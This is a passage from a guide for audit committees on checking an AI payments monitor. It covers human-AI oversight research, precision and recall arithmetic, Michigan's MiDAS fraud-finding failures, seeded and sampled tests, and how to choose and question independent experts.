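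This works less well for payments the monitor passed. A shared account number can confirm a suspicion, but few ledger records can prove that a supplier is genuine. A failed check also doesn't show that the monitor's conclusion is wrong. Fok and Weld point out that an impossible route through a maze does not show that no route exists. Likewise, if the passage a language model cites from an email is innocent, the email may still be suspicious for another reason.

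Their argument covers only decisions about individual cases. They accept that explanations of a model's reasoning may help people debug or audit the whole model.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

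It mattered more whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. When people were better, the two together did better than either alone, by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54. The first two rows of the table come from one of the studies in the analysis, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for two different tasks. The third row comes from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

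| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Judging beer reviews, with the AI's confidence shown | 82% | 84% | 89% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the system. Most directors couldn't tell a fictitious supplier from a real one by reading a payment record, so on individual payments they are probably like the people judging hotel reviews. Experienced investigators are better placed to overrule the monitor on a single flag. Directors have an advantage when they have information the monitor lacks, such as the fact that a newly acquired subsidiary keeps a separate ledger.

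The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and drew on 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons measured the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain.

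This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors, because the analysis measures overall performance, which would also improve if explanations merely persuaded people to accept advice from a system that was better than they were. The researchers call the finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Even so, this is the broadest evidence on language models so far. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models studied are probably older than those companies now use.

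### Undue distrust

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound advice. In the apartment experiments, people with a model made better estimates of ordinary apartments than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's figure.

Distrusting a monitor can do harm in auditing, because the monitor is often the only source of bad news. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's estimates. The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. If investigators at the manufacturer behave the same way, a purchasing manager could persuade them to dismiss a correct flag by blaming the software.

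However, people don't always favour a human source. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the estimates came from a "Human Expert" instead of a model, and found no significant difference in how closely people followed them. The researchers think this was because participants had seen a dozen estimates and could judge their quality. This suggests that before anyone dismisses a flag as a software error, they should check how often the monitor's earlier flags of that kind proved correct.

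Remedies are harder to judge because people both accept bad advice and reject good advice. Anything that makes people more suspicious will reduce the first error but may increase the second, so a trial that counts only how often people accept bad advice can make a useless remedy look effective.

### Forming a view before seeing the result

Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer, such as a delay before the explanation appears. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these methods reduced acceptance of correct answers as well as wrong ones. Buçinca's participants performed best with the methods they least liked and trusted, so a procedure of this kind may be working even if a committee finds it irritating.

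The third apartment experiment was more encouraging. Its 1,000 participants estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model. When they later saw the model and revised their estimates, those who could see its weights were no worse at correcting its errors than those who couldn't. The researchers think people who first study a case on their own are more likely to notice what is odd about it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers also changed other parts of the procedure and the comparison is between separate experiments.

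Before opening the monitoring paper, members of an audit committee could each take ten minutes to write down which suppliers or subsidiaries worry them and roughly how many irregularities they would expect in a normal year. If the paper then reports none, they can compare that with what they wrote. The Centro directors failed to use what they knew, and this procedure would at least record such knowledge before management's conclusion could influence it.

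### Accountability and incentives

People seem to check more carefully when they feel accountable for the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions did more checking and showed less automation bias. Directors are already accountable in law, but they may feel little personal responsibility for one line on page 300 of a board pack. Naming one member to answer questions about the monitoring paper might make that member feel more responsible for it.

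Larger rewards for correct answers have a similar effect. In one of the maze studies, 114 people earned a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. The highlighted route had more than twice the estimated effect of the larger bonus, so making a conclusion easier to check may help more than giving people a stronger incentive to check it. That comparison comes from a single, rather artificial task that had no bearing on the participants' careers.

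Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for AI-assisted research, who would have to answer without using AI. They expect that knowing they might be audited would encourage staff to understand their work better, although this has yet to be shown. A committee chair could similarly ask the officer who presents the monitoring paper to explain one closed flag from memory.

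### Training

Training is probably the easiest remedy to buy, but these experiments provide little evidence of whether it works, because they don't compare trained people with untrained ones. They show that a little practice isn't enough. Participants in the maze and apartment experiments all practised first and learned whether their answers were right, but many still accepted wrong advice later.

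The examples people practise on may affect whether they notice a system's mistakes. In the first apartment experiment, people trained on ten apartments chosen to represent the model's usual performance, which did not prepare them for one with three bathrooms and one bedroom. Training on a monitor's ordinary successes could make people trust it too much. Training for directors would be more useful if it included several frauds that the monitor had missed, with the score it gave each one.

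Regular use of AI may also weaken the knowledge that overseers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well afterwards. Directors who let AI summarise their board papers may run a similar risk, though reading a board paper is a different task from learning to program.

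### Showing uncertainty

A system can show how confident it is in each answer, which can help people find its mistakes. In each set of 50 reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI made eight mistakes, and seven of them were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. But the AI's raw confidence scores were unreliable, so the researchers had to adjust them to match how often it was right, which a vendor may not have done.

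People also have trouble using the information. The researchers tried an explanation that added the case for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants agreed with the AI less often then, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because people can doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one. The eighth mistake was different because the AI made it confidently, so no display of uncertainty would have drawn attention to it.

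It may therefore be more useful to investigate the payments a monitor is unsure about than to report its uncertainty in the committee paper. Investigators who examine a batch of payments that scored just below the threshold may find frauds that a figure of "91% confidence" would not reveal. The committee can also ask whether anyone has compared the monitor's stated confidence with how often it was right.

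### From online participants to a committee

No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help directors or audit committee members catch an AI system's mistakes, so applying the results above to them involves a fair amount of guesswork.

The participants judged single cases with known answers, typically in about 17 seconds for a review and a minute for a law question, whereas an audit committee may see one sentence about a million payments. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch how a system behaves over many cases and change it if necessary. The experiments are almost entirely about real-time oversight, so they are a better guide to the investigators, who work through flags one after another under time pressure, than to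 the directors who rely on the investigators' decisions to close flags. A committee has good reason to ask whether the explanations investigators see have made them quicker to close flags, and whether they are closing the flags correctly.

The AI in the experiments was also wrong often, in 16% to 35% of cases, so participants had frequent reminders that it could fail. People overseeing a monitor that passes one fictitious supplier in every 10,000 payments get no such reminders, and so may become less alert.

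Committees have some advantages over a person alone at a screen, because members can pool what they know, take a month over a question and send someone to find the answer. But each member may assume that another has done the checking. Gaube and colleagues argue that spreading oversight among several people can make it more effective if each has clearly assigned tasks. They also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A committee that can't obtain case files or have the threshold changed lacks those means, however good the explanations it receives.

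A company could test this itself without waiting for researchers to study directors. It could put an error into an old monitoring paper, give the paper to two groups of managers who have never seen it, include an explanation in only one group's copies, and count how many in each group notice the error. With ten readers in each group, the result would be very rough, but still better evidence than management's belief that the explanation is clear.

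## Testing a conclusion without looking inside the system

To find out how many improper payments a monitor missed, someone has to check a sample of the payments independently and compare their findings with the monitor's. The checkers don't need access to the software, and directors can interpret the results with basic arithmetic.

### The arithmetic behind the committee paper

The committee paper reported 1,000,000 payments and 10,790 flags. To show what each test would reveal, this example assumes that 1,000 of the payments were truly improper, a number nobody at the company knows. It also assumes that the monitor has a recall of 80% and mistakenly flags 1% of the sound payments.

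| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 800 divided by 10,790, or 7.4%, so about 93% of the flags are false alarms. The monitor is still fairly useful, because about one in 13 flagged payments is improper, compared with one in 1,000 payments overall.

Precision also depends on how much fraud there is. If only 100 payments were improper, the same monitor would catch 80 and raise 9,999 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 0.8%. A committee can therefore learn very little from a vendor's precision figure for another client. Recall carries over somewhat better, provided the other client's frauds were of the same kind.

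Overall accuracy is the least useful figure. The monitor classifies 989,810 of the 1,000,000 payments correctly, so management could truthfully call it 99% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate. When faults are rare, a committee should ignore overall accuracy and ask for precision and recall separately.

### Re-checking the flags

The easiest test is to pick some flags at random and have someone who didn't work on them investigate each one from scratch. In a random sample of 200 of the 10,790 flags, about 15 should turn out to be improper. Finding 15 would put precision between about 5% and 12% (95% confidence interval). If the original investigators had closed all 200 as harmless, this result would also show the committee that they had not done their job properly.

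Michigan's unemployment agency ran this kind of check far too late. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to decide which benefit claimants had committed fraud. The system cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

The judge in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed fixed rules. When an employer's wage records did not fit a person's benefit claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. By default, it classified anyone who failed to reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, as having committed intentional fraud. The system had no way to judge intent, and people who did reply could get the same result by ticking certain boxes, even if they also said that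 they had not meant to give false information.

The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect it from tax refunds and wages. The agency demanded $34,475 from Patti Jo Cahoo, including a $28,380 penalty, after she did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account.

Appeals gave an early warning. According to FOX 17, the state Auditor General found that judges had upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them, compared with 21% of the agency's other decisions. Appeals are not a random sample, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but 8% was low enough to justify checking a random sample of the fraud findings.

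### What Michigan's review found

The usually quoted error rate for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports 20,965 wrong findings out of 22,427. The state finished reviewing the rest in August 2017, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports lower rates. The review covered cases that claimants had not appealed.

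| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these percentages imply about 44,000 reversals. The state said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) still gives the 93% figure and says the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. But according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), about 40,000 is the number of people in all the cases under review, including those in which the fraud finding stood.

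The meaning of the 85% depends on how an error is defined. According to the Talent Investment Agency, claimants in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than fraud, but the agency punished people for fraud. A payments monitor could likewise have high precision in detecting unusual invoices and very low precision in detecting theft.

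The 44% is a reason to be cautious about human review. These cases had gone to an investigator, but the court noted that staff could decide cases by applying the same rules as the computer. If a rule is wrong, a person who follows it will confirm the computer's mistake. One of the agency's consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision MiDAS proposed. Under that plan, examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree with it.

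Much of the damage came from a faulty rule that averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and then lost her job would appear to have earned $2,000 a month through March, and so to have lied about being unemployed. The agency's interim statement covers 6,872 reversals in cases that had some staff involvement, and the agency had averaged wages this way in 72% of them. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new.

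Checking a random sample of 30 findings could have exposed this. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, the sample would typically contain 25 or 26 wrong ones. Finding 25 would put the error rate between about 66% and 93%, which is imprecise but enough to justify stopping the system. The checker would have had to phone claimants and employers for weekly wages, because someone who only reread the file would have accepted the averages.

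Some agencies measure errors routinely. The US Department of Labor calculates how often states wrongly deny unemployment benefits. *Workers Denied* (2025), from the workers' rights group NELP, puts the rate at 9% to 19% of denials over the past ten years. These figures show that an agency can track such errors year by year, but they are not a benchmark for MiDAS, because an ordinary denial is a different decision from a fraud finding.

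Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later outlawed fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. Carr reports that in January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) explains that a 2019 ruling had reduced the number of people who could claim.

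### Sampling the payments the monitor passed

Michigan's review covered only people the system had accused, so it could not show how much fraud the system had missed. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a think tank, reports that the agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7% of them, partly through rules in MiDAS. If those rules wrongly cleared people, re-checking accusations would not reveal the mistake.

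Checking a random sample of unflagged payments can easily fail to reveal missed frauds. In the example, the monitor has missed 200 improper payments. If internal audit checks 300 unflagged payments at random, there is a 94% chance that the sample will contain none of the 200, so finding nothing wrong offers little reassurance.

Simple probability determines how much a clean sample proves. If a share *p* of the unflagged payments is faulty, each random payment has a 1 − *p* chance of being sound. The chance that *n* random payments are all sound is *n* copies of 1 − *p* multiplied together, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 300 payments and a fault rate of 5%, the chance of a clean sample is about one in five million, so a clean sample practically rules out a rate that high. With a fault rate of 1%, the chance is about 5%. Statisticians conventionally use a 5% chance as the cutoff, so they treat fault rates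 below about 1% as still plausible.

After *n* payments with no faults, the highest fault rate *p* that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence is given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small values of *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean payments, the fault rate could still be 3/300, or 1%, which would mean about 9,900 missed payments out of 989,210.

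| Random unflagged payments checked, all sound | Highest plausible fault rate | Missed payments at that rate | Recall at that rate | Chance of a clean sample if 200 are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 | 7% | 94% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 45% | 54% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 | 80% | 5% |

The true fraud rate among the unflagged payments is 200 in 989,210, or about 0.02%. By the rule of three, a sample needs about 15,000 payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one fraud. Even a sample that large would measure recall poorly. It would contain three missed frauds on average, and finding three would be consistent with a total of about 40 to 580 missed frauds, which puts recall anywhere from 58% to 95%.

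Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk, and warns that it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Directors should therefore treat 9,900 as the highest number that is plausible after a clean sample of 300, not as an estimate. The true number in the example is 200. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that researchers can also choose a confidence level higher than 95%. At 99%, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

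When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was, how many patients it covered and for how long. Thoroughness matters as much as coverage because the rule of three assumes that the checker recognises every faulty payment. If the checker only compares invoices with orders and so misses half of the forgeries, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. A committee with 300 hours for checking may learn more from 300 thorough checks than from 3,000 quick ones.

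### How a US court tested document-review software

Lawyers regularly deal with a similar problem. In US lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, and large companies use software to find them among millions of emails and files. The other side sees the documents the software found but not the ones it discarded.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois settled in advance how the parties to *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), a price-fixing case brought by buyers against chicken producers, would test their document searches. Each party that used software to screen its documents had to draw random samples of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that reviewers had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had discarded unread.

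The party mixed the 3,000 documents together and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case. The lawyer judged each one without knowing which group it came from or any earlier decision about it. This made it harder to favour the original result, even unconsciously.

The other side received a list of the 3,000 documents with the lawyer's decision on each, copies of the relevant non-privileged documents the search had missed, and an estimate of recall. The table uses invented numbers to show how the estimate works.

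| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Marked irrelevant | 200,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Discarded unread | 700,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 21,000 |

The search found about 90,000 of 115,000 relevant documents, so its recall was about 78%. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with a good search but is not enough on its own to show that the search was good. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents were new and important, or minor and repetitive. An audit committee could assess a monitor's misses in the same way, since missing 200 overcharges of £15 is less serious than missing a single fictitious supplier worth £5 million.

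The order also required a party to disclose documents that its software could not process, for example because of encryption. A committee should likewise ask for a list of the payments that the system could not process.

The test has two weaknesses. The lawyer who judged the sample could work for the party under test and could have taken part in the original review. The test also depended on the collection being complete. Documents that a party had already removed with a keyword search were in none of the three groups, so the recall figure did not count them. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer* (2023), a guide to court decisions on this software, lists cases in which courts allowed such searches beforehand and cases in which they did not.

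Lawyers also dispute how much of a test the other side should see. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) quote an earlier edition of the Sedona guide, which called the disclosure of test documents, including irrelevant ones, one of the most contentious issues in the field. The Broiler Chicken order required a list of every decision but copies of only the relevant documents. A vendor might accept a similar compromise.

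These sample sizes would work badly for payments because fictitious suppliers are much rarer than relevant documents. If there were 200 improper payments among 989,210, a sample of 2,000 would contain none about two-thirds of the time, and the court's formula would then give an estimate of zero missed payments. If the sample contained one, the estimate would be 495 missed payments and a recall of 62%. With two, estimated recall would fall to 45%. A committee can copy the blind review and the sampling of every group, but it needs another way to measure recall.

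The middle group is an exception. Suppose the investigators wrongly closed 100 of the 800 true flags. Those 100 would be among 10,090 closed flags, so a random sample of 500 would contain about five of them. Testing the investigators therefore requires a much smaller sample than testing what the monitor passed.

### Seeded tests

If real frauds are too rare to find by sampling, a company can run a seeded test. Someone plants payments that are known to be improper, such as an invoice from an invented supplier whose bank account belongs to an employee, and counts how many the monitor flags.

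Suppose internal audit plants 60 fraudulent payments and the monitor catches 48. Its estimated recall, the share of frauds it catches, is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 88%. The committee learns more about recall from these 60 payments than it would from 15,000 random ones, though only for frauds like those planted. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted payments. If the monitor caught 192 of 240, the interval would be about 74% to 85%. Even if it caught all 60 in the original test, it could still be missing up to about 5% of such frauds, by the rule of three.

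The committee should ask for the results by kind of fraud, because the total can hide a kind that the monitor misses. Suppose the 60 payments consist of 12 each of five kinds: fictitious suppliers, duplicate invoices, split invoices, altered bank details, and inflated prices from a real supplier. The monitor might catch every case of the first four kinds and none of the inflated prices, which also gives 48 out of 60. Twelve cases are too few to measure recall precisely, but missing all 12 is fairly clear evidence that the monitor rarely catches inflated prices.

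The result depends heavily on who writes the cases. The monitor's developers tend to think of the frauds they designed it to catch. Experienced purchasing staff may write harder cases because they know how the company approves invoices in practice. No one can plant a kind of fraud they haven't thought of, so even a perfect score leaves some kinds untested.

Planting the test cases in a copy of the data is safe but tests only the software. Planting them in the live system also tests whether investigators recognise a fraud when they open the flag, which the committee probably cares about more. For a live test, somebody in the treasury has to make sure that no money leaves the bank, a few senior people need a sealed list of the cases, and the accountants have to remove the planted cases before they prepare the accounts. If news of the test spreads, investigators will be unusually careful that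 month.

### Looking where faults are more likely

A company can make sampling more efficient by checking more payments where it expects problems, but the results don't support conclusions about the payments it didn't check. The same limit applies when auditors select specific items under the rules in the SEC notice.

The simplest targeted check is to examine every unflagged payment above a certain size. If 150 of them exceed £1 million, checking all 150 avoids sampling error for the payments that could do most damage to the accounts. This check would miss smaller thefts, such as a clerk stealing £900 a week.

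Another good place to look is just below the threshold. Suppose the monitor flags payments that score above 80, and 20,000 payments scored between 70 and 80. If those contain 120 of the 200 missed frauds, their fault rate is 0.6%, and a random 500 would contain three on average. Three in 500 implies about 120 in the whole band, so the committee would learn that moving the threshold to 70 would raise recall from 80% to 92%, at the price of 20,000 more flags. (Whether that price is worth paying depends partly on what it costs to investigate a flag.)

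Under the Broiler Chicken order, a party that objected to a proposed keyword search term had to support its objection, for example by estimating how many more relevant and irrelevant documents the term would bring in and giving examples of the irrelevant ones. Similarly, if management says that a lower threshold would produce too many false alarms, the committee can ask for estimates of how many more real problems and false alarms it would flag, with a few examples of the false alarms.

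A sample from just below the threshold can lead someone to overestimate or underestimate the number of missed frauds. Applying its 0.6% fault rate to all 989,210 unflagged payments would give an estimate of nearly 6,000. A clean sample would not rule out missed fraud, because a fraud that leaves no trace in the monitor's features could score 5 and go unflagged at any threshold the company is likely to choose.

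### Past frauds and second methods

The company may already know of some frauds from whistleblowers, banks or the police. Analysts can run the monitor on the records from before each discovery to see whether it would have flagged the fraud. If it catches 20 of 25, recall is again 80%, though with only 25 cases the interval runs from about 61% to 91%.

Old cases have the advantage that real fraudsters designed them. But if the developers used the same cases to train the monitor, the test only shows that it can recognise what it has already seen. And if an earlier version of the monitor found the frauds, the list will leave out the kind that such monitors miss. The committee should ask how each fraud came to light and count only those that were found without any version of the monitor and not used in training.

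A second method can estimate recall by finding frauds that are still undiscovered. Suppose internal audit writes to a large random group of suppliers, using contact details from public registers, and finds 100 improper payments. If the monitor had flagged 80 of these, its recall is about 80%. This works only if the frauds it finds are typical of all frauds. If both methods depend on the same supplier file, they will tend to miss the same forgeries, and the recall estimate will be too high. A second monitor that uses the same data and similar rules would therefore add much less than its price suggests. The Michigan investigators who applied MiDAS's own rules were an extreme case of this overlap.

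Overseers can also easily test whether a language-model monitor is consistent, by having analysts run the same emails through it twice. The FRC's 2026 guidance lists unjustified inconsistency with earlier outputs among the faults of language models. If the monitor flags 40 of 1,000 emails in each run, but only 25 emails are flagged both times, many of its results depend on chance. Even perfect consistency would be weak evidence that the monitor is right, because it can make the same mistake every time.

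### What the tests cost

A thorough check of one payment, including a call to the supplier, might take an hour. If so, the tests in the example compare as follows.

| Test | What it measures | Rough cost | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-check 200 random flags | Precision, and the quality of the investigators' work | 200 hours | The checker applies the same faulty rule |
| Check 300 random unflagged payments | Whether missed faults are common | 300 hours | A clean result looks like proof that there are none |
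| Check 15,000 random unflagged payments | Recall, roughly | 15,000 hours, or about eight years' work for one person | Checkers hurry and miss forgeries |
| Plant 60 improper payments | Recall for the kinds planted | A few weeks to prepare and run | The cases are too easy, or the total hides a blind spot |
| Check 500 payments just below the threshold | What a lower threshold would catch | 500 hours | Somebody applies the result to all unflagged payments |
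| Rerun the monitor on past frauds | Recall for frauds the company knows about | A few days, if the old data still exist | The developers trained the monitor on the same cases |
| Repeat the work by another method | Recall for frauds the second method can find | Often the most, apart from the 15,000 checks | Both methods have the same weakness |

Most committees should begin with the flags and a seeded test, which together take a few hundred hours and cover both kinds of error. If nobody has ever checked any unflagged payments, the random sample of 300 is still worth checking because it would expose a monitor that was failing badly. If 2% of the unflagged payments were faulty, the sample would almost certainly include at least one.

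### Settling the test in advance

A committee that orders a test without first agreeing how to interpret the result may argue about it afterward. Management can say that the planted frauds were unrealistic, that the sample was too small, or that a payment the monitor missed was not improper. These objections may be correct, but nobody can easily tell whether management would have raised them if the monitor had passed.

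The Broiler Chicken order dealt with most of this in advance. It set the sample sizes, the reviewer's qualifications and the formula. A party that thought the samples too burdensome had to say so promptly. If the parties disagreed about whether a search was complete, a court-appointed specialist called a special master would decide, but they could ask the judge to review her decision.

Parties who agree on how to run a test may still disagree about its result. In a later case, *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2020) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida records that the parties had a written protocol for testing a sample of the discarded documents, but after several meetings could not agree how many of the sampled documents were relevant. They settled the dispute by agreeing to further searches.

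An audit committee can put its terms on one page. The page should define an improper payment, with two or three borderline examples, because the meaning of the Michigan figures depended on whether an honest mistake counted as fraud. It should name someone to judge disputed cases who neither runs the monitor nor reports to whoever does. It should also state what will follow from each result. For example, if the monitor catches fewer than 45 of 60 planted payments, or fewer than half of any one kind, management will return within two months with a plan to fix it.

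The terms should also cover repeat tests. If management changes the monitor after a poor result and runs it again on the same 60 payments, a better score may show only that the monitor was fitted to those 60. A second test needs new cases, and the committee should see both results.

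## Choosing independent experts and hearing them directly

Somebody competent has to design a seeded test or a blind re-check, and directors who can't judge the monitor may be no better at judging that person. If the company's data scientist calls the monitor sound and a consultant disagrees, the directors can't settle the matter by reading the code. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001) was more hopeful, arguing in *Experts* that a novice who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have good reasons for trusting one expert over another. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the other option, having the novice judge the issue herself, "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them such an advantage.

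### Five signs a novice can use

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about an expert, all of them fallible.

Directors can't tell whether a technical claim about the monitor is true, but when they question two experts, they can notice that one answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman thinks this is a reasonable sign of greater knowledge. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, because they can come from coaching or from practice, and some consultants present to boards every week. A committee can reduce the advantage of polish by putting its hardest questions in writing and giving both experts a few days to reply.

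Agreement from other experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly by their own routes. Suppose a committee thinks the monitor is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and hires a consultant who would approve 90% of sound monitors and 30% of unsound ones. Her approval is three times as likely if the monitor is sound, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. A second consultant's approval multiplies the odds again, by

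When one expert has already approved a monitor, the strength of a second expert's approval as evidence that the monitor is sound depends on how many times more likely the second expert is to approve if the monitor is sound than if it is unsound.

If he runs his own tests and is as reliable as she is, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, and the probability rises to 90%. But if he only reads her report, and endorses such reports 80% of the time whether or not they are right, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and the probability stays at 75%. It would stay there even if ten more people endorsed the report in the same way. Goldman compares such people to the followers of a guru. The committee should therefore ask what each new supporter checked that the previous one hadn't.

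Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a professional body certifies people who have mastered what it considers fundamental. If the profession is wrong about the fundamentals, its certificates are weak evidence of expertise. He cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Certificates in AI assurance are probably too new for anyone to know whether their holders do better work.

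An expert's interests are often easier to discover than her competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. A committee can ask what else a consultant sells to the company and whether she hopes to sell it a replacement monitor. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to detect, because the people a committee would consult about it share it too.

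Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Most people can't work out when the next eclipse will be, but anyone can check on the day whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Novices can seldom get such a record, but a committee can create a small one by asking each expert, before a seeded test, to write down which of the planted payments the monitor will miss. The directors can then count the correct predictions without understanding how either expert made them. This exercise only tests how well an expert knows the monitor's weaknesses on the planted frauds, so a good score is a reason to trust her somewhat more, but not to accept everything she says.

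### Where the expertise can come from

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A director with AI knowledge | Takes part whenever the board discusses the monitor | Has no time to test it, and colleagues may leave all the questions to her |
| Internal audit | Knows the company and can reach its data and staff | May lack AI skills, and has to criticise colleagues |
| A retained adviser | Answers to the committee and can teach its members | Sees what management provides, and may want to keep the contract |
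| Outside assurance | Tests a stated claim against set criteria | Covers only that claim |
| Two experts asked to disagree | Each has a reason to look for the weak points in the other's case | Costs more, and can make a settled question look open |

Internal audit is well suited to routine checks, such as whether investigators close flags properly. A retained adviser is more useful when the committee doesn't yet know what to ask. Outside assurance suits a narrow claim that other people will rely on, such as that the monitor flags at least 75% of duplicate invoices.

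Asking two experts to challenge each other makes sense when a mistake would be very harmful, such as when a company is about to accuse staff of theft based on a monitor's output. English civil judges, who often have to decide technical questions outside their training, can order the two sides' experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. A committee could ask for the same kind of statement, which should be only a page or two long. If the experts agree, the committee shouldn't press them to look for disagreements.

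### Should the board have an AI expert?

The closest precedent for a designated AI expert is the "audit committee financial expert" in the United States. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. The Act and the SEC's rules require listed companies to disclose whether their audit committee has such an expert and, if not, to explain why. The SEC's definition includes both accountants and people who have supervised them, so a former chief executive can qualify. To avoid deterring candidates, the SEC stated that the title brings no additional duties or liability.

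DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) studied how share prices moved when US companies appointed new directors to their audit committees. Prices rose when the director had accounting expertise, but not when the director had only the looser, supervisory kind of financial expertise. The rise was concentrated in companies that already had fairly strong governance. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because it shows what investors expected, not whether the accounts became more accurate. The appointments also came before the rule took full effect. Appointing an expert doesn't guarantee good oversight, since a former accounting professor chaired Enron's audit committee.

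If the comparison holds, boards need to define "AI expert" narrowly. Someone who has tested models and found faults in them is likely to be more useful than an executive who once sponsored an AI project. The tester can recognise an evasive answer that her colleagues may miss, and tell them which outside specialist to hire.

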